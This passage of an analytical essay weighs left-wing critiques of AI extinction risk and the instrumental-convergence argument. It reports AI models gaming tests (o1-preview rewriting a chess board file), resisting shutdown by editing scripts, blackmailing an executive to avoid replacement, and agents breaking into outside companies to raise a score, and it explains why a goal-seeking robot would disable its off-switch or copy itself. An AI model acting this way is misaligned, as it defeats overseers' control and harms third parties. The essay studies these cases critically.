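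AI Now finds a precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its supporters promised broad advances in AI and warned that Japan would otherwise dominate the field. The programme failed by its own standards. Promises can evidently attract a lot of money without coming true, but the government stopped paying when the results did not come. The present boom, by contrast, also has paying customers.

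O'Sullivan writes that people have predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century, and that the date has kept moving back. He thinks this distance is convenient because it is near enough to justify investment but too far off for anyone to hold the forecasters to account. His description fits older forecasts better than recent ones. By late 2024, company leaders were talking about as little as two years, so they could be proved wrong while they still need their investors.

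The promise of AGI appeals to investors because it would replace paid workers, a motive Marxists would recognise. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, a post about an article in the American socialist magazine, describes a compliant AGI as the worker capitalists dream of, who needs no wages or bathroom breaks and cannot join a union. Yudkowsky described the same motive in an interview quoted in HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025). He said that companies were spending $500 billion on data centres to sell employers subscriptions at $2,000 a month, not to sell people subscriptions at $20 a month. On this view, AGI talk attracts money because investors think it might be true and that they would profit if it were.

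AI Now also claims that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its best example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who played down the climate harm from data centres. Schmidt said that people are not set up to coordinate a solution to climate change, so AI has the best chance of finding one. No harm can outweigh a benefit of that size, and nobody can check the benefit in advance. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, similarly objects that many leading proponents of AI treat AGI as inevitable, which leaves people nothing to decide.

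For this claim to hold in general, such arguments would have to succeed. Schmidt's remark shows that powerful people use them, and AI Now thinks both the Biden and Trump administrations accepted the idea of a race to AGI. Local opponents have been harder to persuade. For example, the volunteers in Cerrillos, Chile, stopped Google's data centre over its demand for water.

### Do warnings of extinction help the companies?

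Promises of enormous profits appeal to investors. The technology journalist Brian Merchant argues that a company can also gain by saying that its product might kill them, because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. He calls this practice "doom marketing". Katch, in the socialist newsletter *Capitalist Unrealism*, quotes Merchant's main example. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Mythos, that was too dangerous to release to the public. About two months later, it had raised $65 billion and was selling a model of the same class that it described as safe for general use.

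The timing fits this explanation, but it would look the same if Anthropic had meant the warning and used the two months to add safeguards. The company's revenue was also growing very quickly, which would interest investors whatever its executives said about danger. To separate these causes, we would need to compare companies that warn with companies that don't, such as Meta. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculative, yet Meta became one of the four biggest spenders on AI. Warnings may help a company raise money, but they are not necessary for it.

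The order of events in 2023 also counts against extinction talk as the main cause of the boom. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold that year, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT caused the interest and investment, which then made people worry about the risks. Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI in January 2023, four months before the statement on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues go too far when they say there is no evidence for influence in the other direction, since warnings about the risks helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic. But most of the money came after the companies had technology to demonstrate.

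O'Sullivan thinks executives gain authority as well as money. By warning of a catastrophe, they become "humanity's reluctant guardians", the only people who understand the danger and can protect everyone else from it. He says this role conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a small group. El Louadi (2025) goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that the leading companies gain immunity from antitrust and privacy law by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety.

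The claim of immunity is false for at least Google, which lost two monopoly cases in American courts in 2024 and 2025. O'Sullivan's version is harder to dismiss. If he is right, companies should welcome general talk of danger but resist rules that would bind them. A 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models provided a test. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although OpenAI's chief executive had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it might hinder innovation.

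OpenAI's treatment of its staff also fits O'Sullivan's account. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements deterred employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that companies exploit fear, since OpenAI was restricting discussion of harm. But a company can benefit from its chief executive's warnings that AI may one day be dangerous and still be harmed by an employee's warning that its current product is dangerous.

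However, companies do not usually exaggerate the dangers of what they sell. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies spent decades playing them down. AI companies also asked for legislation in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with wanting as little regulation as possible, though companies can ask for rules that suit them.

Not all investors benefit from talk of extinction, either. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests heavily in AI, listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. A Marxist can answer that capitalists have conflicting interests. Meta was giving its models away, so rules on releasing powerful models threatened its strategy more than they threatened companies that kept their models private. This is a good answer, but a Marxist who gives it has to drop the general claim that extinction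 talk serves capital and say instead which companies it serves and when.

O'Sullivan attributes the spread of the idea more to donors than to companies. Some wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, have funded university centres, policy groups and research on AI risk. He adds that members of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce had links to the movement. This part of his account is well supported, but most of these donors appear to have funded the work because they believed in the danger, just as donors to other movements believe in their causes.

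### Does it distract people from present harms?

The most common complaint about extinction talk is that it takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. O'Sullivan says that warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by an algorithm and moderators who watch violent material for low pay become "background noise". El Louadi adds that governments waste effort on rules for systems that don't exist, while the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

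One part of this claim is easy to test. If people have a fixed amount of concern, reading about extinction should make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

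Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

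The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

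The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, and most of the changes in concern about immediate harm were also increases. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in May, which is what the distraction claim predicts. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the rises of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 passed. The fall in May narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger experiment in June.

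In every group of the June experiment, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. Hoes was not an advocate for the people who warn of extinction. She referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, in a passage quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics have years of news coverage in mind. People can also rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but newspapers have limited front-page space and ministries have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez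 Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

The evidence about governments is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk but signed several others on deepfakes and fake content, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan notes that the order's strongest duties applied to the developers of very large future models. Both descriptions of the order are accurate. O'Sullivan's best example is Britain, whose taskforce concentrated on extreme risks. But to show that the taskforce was a distraction, he would need evidence that it led the government to drop, or never begin, work on present harms.

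Swoboda and colleagues accept that the two concerns can sometimes compete. For example, removing prejudice from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe. They find the general claim largely unsupported, though one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

There is also reason to doubt that extinction talk could distract the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mainly for campaigning and policy organisations, find that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement. People avoid thinking about death, struggle to connect extinction with their own lives, and worry more about jobs, relationships and mental health. If extinction talk has pushed other subjects aside, it has probably done so among officials, donors and researchers.

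### Ranking minds on a single scale

Pasquinelli's explanation is about the word "intelligence". He argued in *The Eye of the Master* that AI grew out of the tests psychologists used to grade people for work. He adds that any comparison between machine and human intelligence implies a judgement about people, because it marks some workers as replaceable and others as not. In an interview, *What is AI?* (Anderson, 2024), he traces these tests further back, to nineteenth-century scientists who measured skulls hoping to prove that Europeans were more intelligent than Africans.

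Pasquinelli also thinks that people are now measured against AI. *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence* takes an example from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tests 15-year-old students around the world. In 2023, the OECD gave ChatGPT questions from that test and compared the results with the students'. Pasquinelli objects that this makes a machine the standard for judging children, and that schools and employers may come to value only what the machine cannot do.

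If AGI talk inherits this way of ranking people, we would expect its advocates to place minds on a single scale, preferably one taken from psychology, and they often do. Some researchers measure progress towards AGI with tests adapted from those psychologists give people. On one such scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a drawing of a line that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee and a "village idiot" to Einstein, and then far beyond. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that exponential growth in intelligence makes sense only if intelligence can be put on such a line.

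The link to the ranking of people is weaker than it looks, however. In his drawing, Bostrom puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side to show how small the differences between people are. *General intelligence*, an entry in a glossary by people who write about AI risk, says that the term does not mean IQ or Spearman's common factor. Spearman's factor comes from differences between people, so it would disappear if everyone had the same score on every test. People would still be able to learn cooking, chess and law, which chimpanzees cannot, and AGI refers to that shared breadth.

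The same glossary entry mentions a measure by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter that uses no human scores at all:

intelligence = Σ 2^−*K* × *V*

The sum runs over every task a computer could set. *V* is the reward the system can expect to earn on a task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description 1/1,024, so simple tasks count most. This is a single scale, as Pasquinelli would predict, but it can't be calculated, so nobody could use it to sort workers.

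Pasquinelli's account helps explain why the vocabulary of AGI sounds natural to employers and schools, which have ranked people by test scores for a century. It explains much less about the fear of extinction, because someone could reject every scale of intelligence and still worry about a machine that was better than people at programming, persuasion and planning.

### The power of owners and the power of machines

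In *Capital*, Marx describes a confusion he calls fetishism, in which relations between people appear to be properties of things. Someone who says that the market has closed a factory is describing its owners' decision as if it were a natural event. Several critics think that talk of superintelligence involves the same confusion, because people say that AI will take jobs or seize control even though companies decide what to build and whom to dismiss.

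Pasquinelli (2016), in *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning*, calls AI "animism for the rich". He writes that California's "ruling-class engineers" imagine minds in data centres, as people once imagined them in the night or the forest, and that they usually do this instead of facing political questions. Portella (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, finds "misplaced class anxiety" in stories about rebellious machines. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers rise up and kill their masters. Portella borrows the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea that people fear robots because they treat machines as slaves.

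The claim that extinction talk hides the owners fits some executives better than it fits independent critics of AI. Some executives say little about companies and profits when they present AGI as something that will simply arrive. Their belief in inevitable progress belongs to a Silicon Valley tradition that Boucher and McAvan (2026) trace back to the 1990s in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. Independent critics, however, often name the owners. Yudkowsky's remark about $2,000 subscriptions is about employers and wages, and in 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause for six months, which assumes that they could.

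Portella's version is much harder to test. If the fear comes from a master's anxiety, it should be strongest among people who employ others. Consistent with this, the ordinary participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated extinction as less likely than present harms. However, a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite found that the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome such as extinction if AI reached human level. Most researchers are employees, and they know more than most people about what the machines can do.

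An event can also involve both kinds of power. OpenAI built and was responsible for the agents that escaped its test environment in July 2026, but no one there had told them to break out. A description of the incident has to include the company to show who was to blame, and what the agents did to explain why people were alarmed.

### When a speaker's interest matters

None of these explanations shows that AI is safe. Suvin, for example, fears that AI will help to kill millions of people in wars, but calls the idea of a superior machine intelligence that saves or damns us "silly" without arguing against it. El Louadi does give arguments, saying that extinction talk works as an ideological distraction and that nobody has seen a machine improve itself without human direction. The first claim does not support the second, which has to be checked against what AI systems do. He made the second claim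 in November 2025, and a year later AI companies were proposing waiting periods before they used a new model to help build the next one.

A speaker's motives do matter when we are relying on the speaker's word. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and an executive warns you about it. If the executive would have given the warning 60% of the time whether or not the danger was real, your estimate should stay at 10%. Now suppose the warning comes from someone who would give it 50% of the time if the danger were real and only 5% of the time if it weren't. This warning is ten times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, and the probability rises to about 53%.

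Exposing the executive's motive therefore returns your estimate to 10% but gives you no reason to go lower. Critics who show that extinction talk is profitable remove one reason to believe in extinction, but they often write as if they had given evidence against it.

By this reasoning, Altman's warnings deserve less weight than those of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Reassurances deserve the same scrutiny, since Clegg worked for a company that stood to lose from strict rules, and researchers who study present harms compete with safety researchers for grants. Good's argument about machines designing machines is different, because anyone can examine its steps without trusting him.

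Money can also distort the evidence without anyone being insincere. O'Sullivan says that young researchers see where the funding and prestige are and choose to work on superintelligence over present harms. If donors mainly support people who already take extinction seriously, there will be more papers on the subject whether or not the danger grows, so the number of papers is weak evidence of danger. Companies spend far more on showing that their products are useful and safe, and the resulting evidence is weak for the same reason.

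AI companies' motives matter most when only the companies have the evidence. Outsiders can check a proof or repeat a survey, but they often have to rely on the company that built an unreleased model to report how it behaved in testing. That company may gain from making the model sound powerful, safe or both. Its motives would matter much less if outside evaluators had access to the model.

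## How do left critics answer the argument that a capable AI could have harmful goals?

The main technical argument for AI risk does not rest on anyone's word, so exposing a speaker's motives does nothing to refute it. It holds that a capable AI system could do enormous harm without hating anyone, because people might stand between the system and its goal. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012) refined it in *The Superintelligent Will*. It has four premises:

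1. People will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Capability does not determine which goals a system has.
3. Most goals give a capable system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Developers may fail to give a system the goals they intend.

If all four are true, a system could end up with a goal that nobody intended, and take resources or resist control to achieve it. This would lead to catastrophe only if people were also unable to stop the system. Left critics dispute different steps of the argument, and an objection that refutes one step may not refute the others.

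### Chess robots and paperclips

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. Suppose it can win 10,000 games over its working life, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off today. If it does nothing, it can expect to win 5,000 games. If it spends a day disabling the switch, it gives up 10 wins but can expect the other 9,990. Since its goal gives it no reason to leave the switch alone, a robot that picks the action with the most expected wins will disable it.

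In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Designers can therefore try to counter them. If the robot were penalized 6,000 games for disabling the switch, it would expect to win only 3,990 games by doing so, compared with 5,000 if it left the switch alone. But this penalty covers only the switch. If the robot could copy itself to another computer by giving up 100 games, it could still expect to win 9,900. Omohundro wants designers to build in cooperative goals, and he also wants laws and enforcement like those that restrain dangerous people.

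Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a truly intelligent robot need not decide that chess isn't worth all this trouble. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could excel at all three and still have only one final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom borrows a human example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

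The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible and doesn't predict which ones people will build. Bostrom points out in a note that the thesis doesn't mean designers could easily give a system whatever goal they liked. He suspects that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to install than human values.

Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's version of Omohundro's drives. He lists survival, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as means that would help with almost any goal. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns, though few feel an urge to, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Even a modest goal can create a large demand for resources. A system with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then keep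 acquiring equipment to check that there were 32, as long as checking had no downside for it.

### Will anyone build such a system?

The argument that a capable AI could have harmful goals hardly matters if nobody can build a very capable system. *Artificial Intelligence as Class Struggle*, an essay from New Zealand's International Socialist Organisation, doubts that AGI is just a question of scale, a view it attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. It points out that philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what intelligence is, and that human creativity, intention and memory work in complicated ways that scientists do not fully understand. It concludes that this limits how intelligent a machine can be without human intervention.

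Disagreement over a definition does not limit what a machine can do. Biologists still argue about how to define life, but that does not make bacteria less dangerous. The claim about human creativity is more substantial, but testing it would require knowing which tasks machines will fail at. Pasquinelli's dismissal of autonomous AI as "pure fantasy" and Crawford's denial that AI is intelligent also bear on this first premise, and they have the same weakness. Neither remark addresses what goals a very capable system would have if someone built one.

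A more philosophical objection is that a machine cannot have goals because nothing matters to it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers a version in which having goals requires a body and a place in a social world. He thinks this should make us somewhat less confident in the argument for harmful AI goals, but he doubts that it is decisive. Future systems might meet the requirement, and a weaker kind of goal may be enough to cause harm, just as a guided missile is dangerous even though it does not care about its target.

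Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University research blog, raises the technical objection that a program's goal means nothing outside the set of possibilities its designers defined. This is true of AlphaGo Zero, which could only place stones on a board. It could not disable a switch because no move in Go does that.

Language models that act as agents are different, since their options include almost anything a person can do with a computer. In early 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several models to beat a powerful chess program and let them type commands on the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in more than a third of its games, for instance by rewriting the file that recorded where the pieces stood, though nobody had suggested this. The test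 is good evidence that companies now build systems that pursue goals by means their designers did not list, but weaker evidence of how capable such systems will become.

The argument also doesn't require a sudden "intelligence explosion". The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang finds that idea less plausible the more closely he examines it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. But Bales describes two more ordinary ways progress could speed up. AI tools can help researchers build better AI, and profits from AI can pay for more research.

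Some critics do not dispute any of the premises. Matthew Butterick, for example, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, calls the question of literal extinction "esoteric" in *Extinction-level capitalism* and compares it to a lightning strike. He is more worried that AI will slowly take economic and political power away from most people. A writer may reasonably choose to study the more likely danger, but that is no reason to think the argument about harmful goals is wrong.

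### Would a more intelligent system have better goals?

Chiang's best-known objection, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), responds to Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang finds it odd that such a machine could solve problems no human can but could not step back and consider whether its plan was a good idea. He calls the ability to step back in this way "insight" and writes that a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" that endless strawberry fields are in nobody's interest.

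This answer denies orthogonality without giving a reason to reject it. The machine might understand that people would hate its plan and still have no goal that would make their hatred a reason to change it. People often understand values they don't share. An atheist historian, for example, can explain exactly what a medieval monk believed about sin.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more careful version of this objection in 2021. They argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could outwit humanity requires general intelligence, which would include the ability to think about what is worth doing. Orthogonality requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a goal. If the two claims use the word differently, they cannot be combined to show that AI is an existential risk.

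Müller and Cannon have found a gap in the argument, though it does not look impossible to fill. Defenders of the argument must say whether a machine could plan well enough to defeat people without being able to question its own goals. Bostrom's paper partly answers this. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan very well. A machine that could examine its goals would also have to judge them by some standard, and if it started with the wrong one, it might approve of the goals it already had.

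William Gillis, an American anarchist, engages with Bostrom more directly than most writers on the left. His review of *Superintelligence*, *No, no, no. What if we're not doomed that way?*, published on Human Iterations, praises the book but rejects orthogonality. He starts from what happens when a mind learns that its picture of the world was wrong. Suppose a medieval king built a machine to keep his subjects' four humours in balance. Once the machine learned modern medicine, it would discover that the humours do not exist and have to work out whether its goal now meant health, long life or something else.

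Gillis thinks people survive such discoveries because their values are fuzzy and they can try out several new versions. In his view, a mind with rigidly fixed values would be too bad at science to overpower us. He therefore expects any intelligence that dangerous to revise its values as it learns, so it would be unlikely to keep a pointless goal such as making paperclips.

This argument counts against the premise because it gives a mechanism that connects capability with goals. But it shows at most that a scientific mind's goals would change, not that they would become kinder. Gillis himself calls it an open question what values much smarter minds would adopt. Human history is not reassuring, since Wernher von Braun's gift for engineering did not stop him from developing rockets that slave labourers built. If Gillis is right, developers also face a harder task, because even if they installed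 the goals they intended, those goals could change as the system learned.

### Do goals come from society?

Marxists have a more distinctive reason to doubt orthogonality. If people acquire their aims by growing up in a society, it may be a mistake to imagine a mind as a planning device with a goal plugged in. *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (Villarreal, 2023) develops this thought using the French Marxist Louis Althusser's concept of "interpellation", the process by which institutions call on people to take up a role. For example, a passer-by who turns round when a policeman shouts "hey you" has become a suspect.

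Villarreal argues that language models take up roles in a similar way. If a user tells a chatbot that it is a scientist, it answers like one. Microsoft gave its Bing chatbot a hidden text describing its character, and when the chatbot began to talk about its secret desires, the company added a line forbidding it to discuss itself. Villarreal thinks a system whose goals consist of words, unlike a paperclip maximiser, would remain open to persuasion. He sees no reason for anyone to build a system with a fixed mathematical goal.

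Villarreal also objects to the assumption that intelligent agents have consistent preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains why inconsistency harms an agent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without being satisfied. Villarreal replies that people are inconsistent and that this helps them adapt to a changing world. Bostrom partly agrees, since he thinks an agent may lose little by leaving some inconsistencies alone if nobody is trying to exploit it. But human conquerors with muddled preferences have still taken over other people's land, so an agent can be dangerous without having perfectly consistent preferences.

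To challenge orthogonality, the social view has to explain how training gives a system its goals. Villarreal comes closer to this than the other critics here, and a later experiment supports part of his account. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples never mentioned ethics or AI. When the researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave users dangerous advice. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class.

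The code was identical in both cases, so the difference in the model's behavior came from the code's social meaning. Writing flawed code for a teacher is helpful, while giving it to an unsuspecting customer is a betrayal. In each case, the model seems to have learned the character of someone who would act that way, which fits Villarreal's idea of interpellation well.

The experiment does not support Villarreal's reassurance. He wrote that the most hostile behaviour came from models that people had directly told to be hostile, but no one had told this model to be hostile. The experiment is strong evidence that developers can give a system a character they did not intend. It is also moderate evidence for orthogonality, because a small amount of training greatly changed the model's apparent aims but left most of its abilities in place. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of a far more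 capable system.

The social objection would be stronger if it made a prediction. Its defenders could argue that a system becomes highly capable only by absorbing human language, and that this also gives it human concerns that become harder to remove as it learns more. Bostrom's strange minds might then be possible in principle but very unlikely to come out of a company's training programme. Researchers could test this by measuring how much training it takes to give weaker and stronger models a bizarre goal. If the amount rose steeply with capability, the argument for risk would be much weaker.

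This version is hard to defend because self-play produced a superhuman Go player without any human language, and reinforcement learning increasingly rewards language models for results instead of for resembling people. Human concerns also include greed, revenge and conquest, so a system that had fully absorbed them would be less alien than Bostrom's sand-counter but might be no safer for people.

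### Is the corporation already the dangerous machine?

Chiang's essay is better known for claiming that we already live among machines that completely lack insight, and "we just call them corporations". He argues that technology companies pursue growth single-mindedly, try to destroy their competitors and ignore the damage. When their executives imagine a superintelligence, he thinks they are really picturing "no-holds-barred capitalism". Leggett, quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), similarly describes a "corporate market machine" with "the single, overarching goal of obtaining a return to capital". Butterick thinks Bostrom's paperclip example fits economic harm well, and adds that people would become tenants in a "neofeudalist paperclip empire" long before they died out.

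Chiang's description of companies has a lot of truth in it, but it cannot refute the argument that a capable AI could have harmful goals. Scott Alexander replied to him four weeks later on his blog Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He compares Chiang's reasoning to saying that because fusion power plants would resemble stars, stars are the real fusion plants and nobody will ever build the other kind. Companies and AI systems could both be what he calls non-human optimisers, and could be dangerous for the same reason.

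Chiang's comparison depends on instrumental convergence. Google sells advertisements, Amazon sells goods and Uber sells rides, but each has reason to seek cash, data, market share and friendly laws. Without that convergence, Chiang would have no general pattern to criticise. His example also supports orthogonality, because it shows that a system can contain all the relevant knowledge and still not act on it. As Chiang says, the people who run a company can see the harm it does, but capitalism does not reward them for acting on what they see. Alexander makes the same point about Facebook, which consists of people who know that users value their friends offline.

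Chiang even supplies evidence for the fourth premise. He finds it ironic that engineers hope to make AI friendly when society has failed to teach companies any ethics. Governments have had centuries to learn how to control companies, so that failure is a reason to expect the engineers to fail too.

Several readers of Slate Star Codex defended Chiang by saying that he was writing about capitalism and used AI only as a way to look at it. This is a fair reading of most of the essay. However, Chiang also writes that the sincerity of people's fears about superintelligence "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and the comparison with companies doesn't support that doubt.

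If anything, the comparison with companies should increase the worry about AI. A company can act only through employees, who sometimes refuse orders, go on strike or talk to journalists. It moves slowly because people have to meet and make decisions, and a court can jail its directors. An AI system that did the employees' work would have none of these limits unless people built some in. Anyone who thinks companies are already hard to control should therefore expect a company without people to be harder to control.

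Marxists would also object to Chiang's remedy. He wants companies to have a change of heart and says this doesn't require them to abandon capitalism, but a company that changed alone would lose ground to its competitors. Competitive pressure also matters for the fourth premise, because developers who succeed in giving a system the goals they intend may still have chosen harmful ones.

### How much does instrumental convergence predict?

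The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has tested instrumental convergence with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. In a 2024 paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, he asks what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance, and prefer choices that keep more options open. He does not find a general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the results only weakly support a prediction of catastrophe.

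A system with random desires tends to prefer the choice that leaves it more options. Suppose its future can turn out in ten ways, and each is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest. If shutdown leads to one of them and staying on lets it choose among the other nine, it will prefer to stay on 90% of the time. But if it has to choose between two final outcomes, one with a great deal of money and one with none, random desires will favour each half the time, because there is nothing left to do with the money.

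This is more useful to a sceptic than the comparison with companies, because it shows which part of the premise is weak. It is limited, though, because developers do not choose goals at random. They train systems to complete long tasks, for which staying on and having more computing power usually help. Bostrom's own exception supports the sceptic, since an agent that faces rivals of similar strength may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources.

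Experiments since 2025 give the premise some support. Palisade Research gave language models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models altered the shutdown program so they could continue, in some cases even after being told to let it run. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that this behaviour vanished in their tests once they told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority over the task, which suggests the models had misjudged what people wanted. Palisade later reported that some models interfered despite clear instructions, so confusion may not fully explain the behaviour.

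Anthropic ran a more dramatic test in June 2025. It had sixteen models from several companies each act as an email assistant at a fictional firm. The firm's messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Several models threatened to expose him in most of their trials. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and it knew of no similar case in real use. The models' training data also included many stories about machines that fight for survival, so the models may have been imitating those stories. The test shows that such behaviour is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it would happen.

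In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies to raise a test score. This was an accident, not a staged temptation of this kind. It is strong evidence for the fourth premise, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. It also supports instrumental convergence, since the agents gained access to other people's computers as a means to a quite different end. But it is weak evidence that a system will form large ambitions of its own, because the agents were pursuing a goal that people had set.

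None of these cases shows that a machine would seek unlimited power, but they make it difficult to treat the pursuit of harmless goals by harmful means as only a thought experiment.

### Could people stop it?

Gillis doubts that a superintelligence could simply take over. He says writers on AI risk ignore the limits of computation. Some problems take so many steps that making a computer a thousand times faster hardly helps, and he thinks predicting what billions of complicated people will do is one of them. Just as no central planner can work out what everyone wants, he argues, a "superintelligent Stalin" could not foresee every act of resistance.

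He is right that no machine could predict people perfectly, but a system seeking power would only have to predict and plan better than its opponents, who would face the same limits of computation. Go has far too many positions for any computer to examine them all, yet AlphaGo Zero beat the best players after examining a tiny fraction of them.

Gillis's political objection is stronger. He argues that any method for completely controlling an AI could become a method for controlling people. A government trying to keep a persuasive machine locked up, for example, might want guards who could never change their minds. He prefers resistance over control, with research open to everyone and severe penalties for anyone who seems to seek unchallenged power. He still grants that a single dominant superintelligence would be a serious danger. But he gives too little weight to two problems with his plan.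 Open research also helps people who mean harm, and he wants to abolish the governments that would normally enforce the penalties.

Powerful AI could also disempower humanity without causing extinction, and Bales distinguishes three ways this could happen. AI systems might dominate people by exercising illegitimate power over them, make it impossible for them to build decent lives, or take away their influence over the direction of civilisation. He concludes that the most radical of these losses would require AI to gain extreme power, which remains speculative, and he does not expect AI to seek power insatiably. His distinctions suit the left's concerns well, since a warehouse worker under an automated manager may already experience some domination.

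Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers tie the danger to machines becoming conscious, or calculate the chance of disaster from very uncertain assumptions. Almost none discuss chips, investment or who owns the data centres. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but Omohundro and Bostrom do not assume consciousness, and the argument does not need a precise probability. The reviewers searched for papers in September 2024, before most of the experiments on shutdown and blackmail. Their conclusion that policymakers need not prioritise these dangers goes beyond their evidence, which is more about how people have argued for the danger than whether it exists.

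Several left-wing writers, including Kjøsen, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni, accept part of the argument. Villarreal thinks that someone will inevitably create AI systems with antisocial goals, and that competition between companies and between states will encourage it. He expects an "ecosystem" of AI systems instead of a single winner, an idea he takes from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram.

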